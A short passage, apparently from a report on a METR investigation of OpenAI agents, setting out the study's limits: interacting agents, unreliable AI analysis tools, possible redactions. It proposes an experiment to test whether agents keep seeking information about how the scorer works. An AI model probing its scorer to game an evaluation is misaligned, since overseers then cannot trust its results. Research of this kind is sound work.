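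About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, so their choices aren't independent observations. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says it noted any redactions important to its conclusions. A controlled experiment could give similar agents tasks they can complete, or tell them exactly how the scorer works, and see whether they still look for information.
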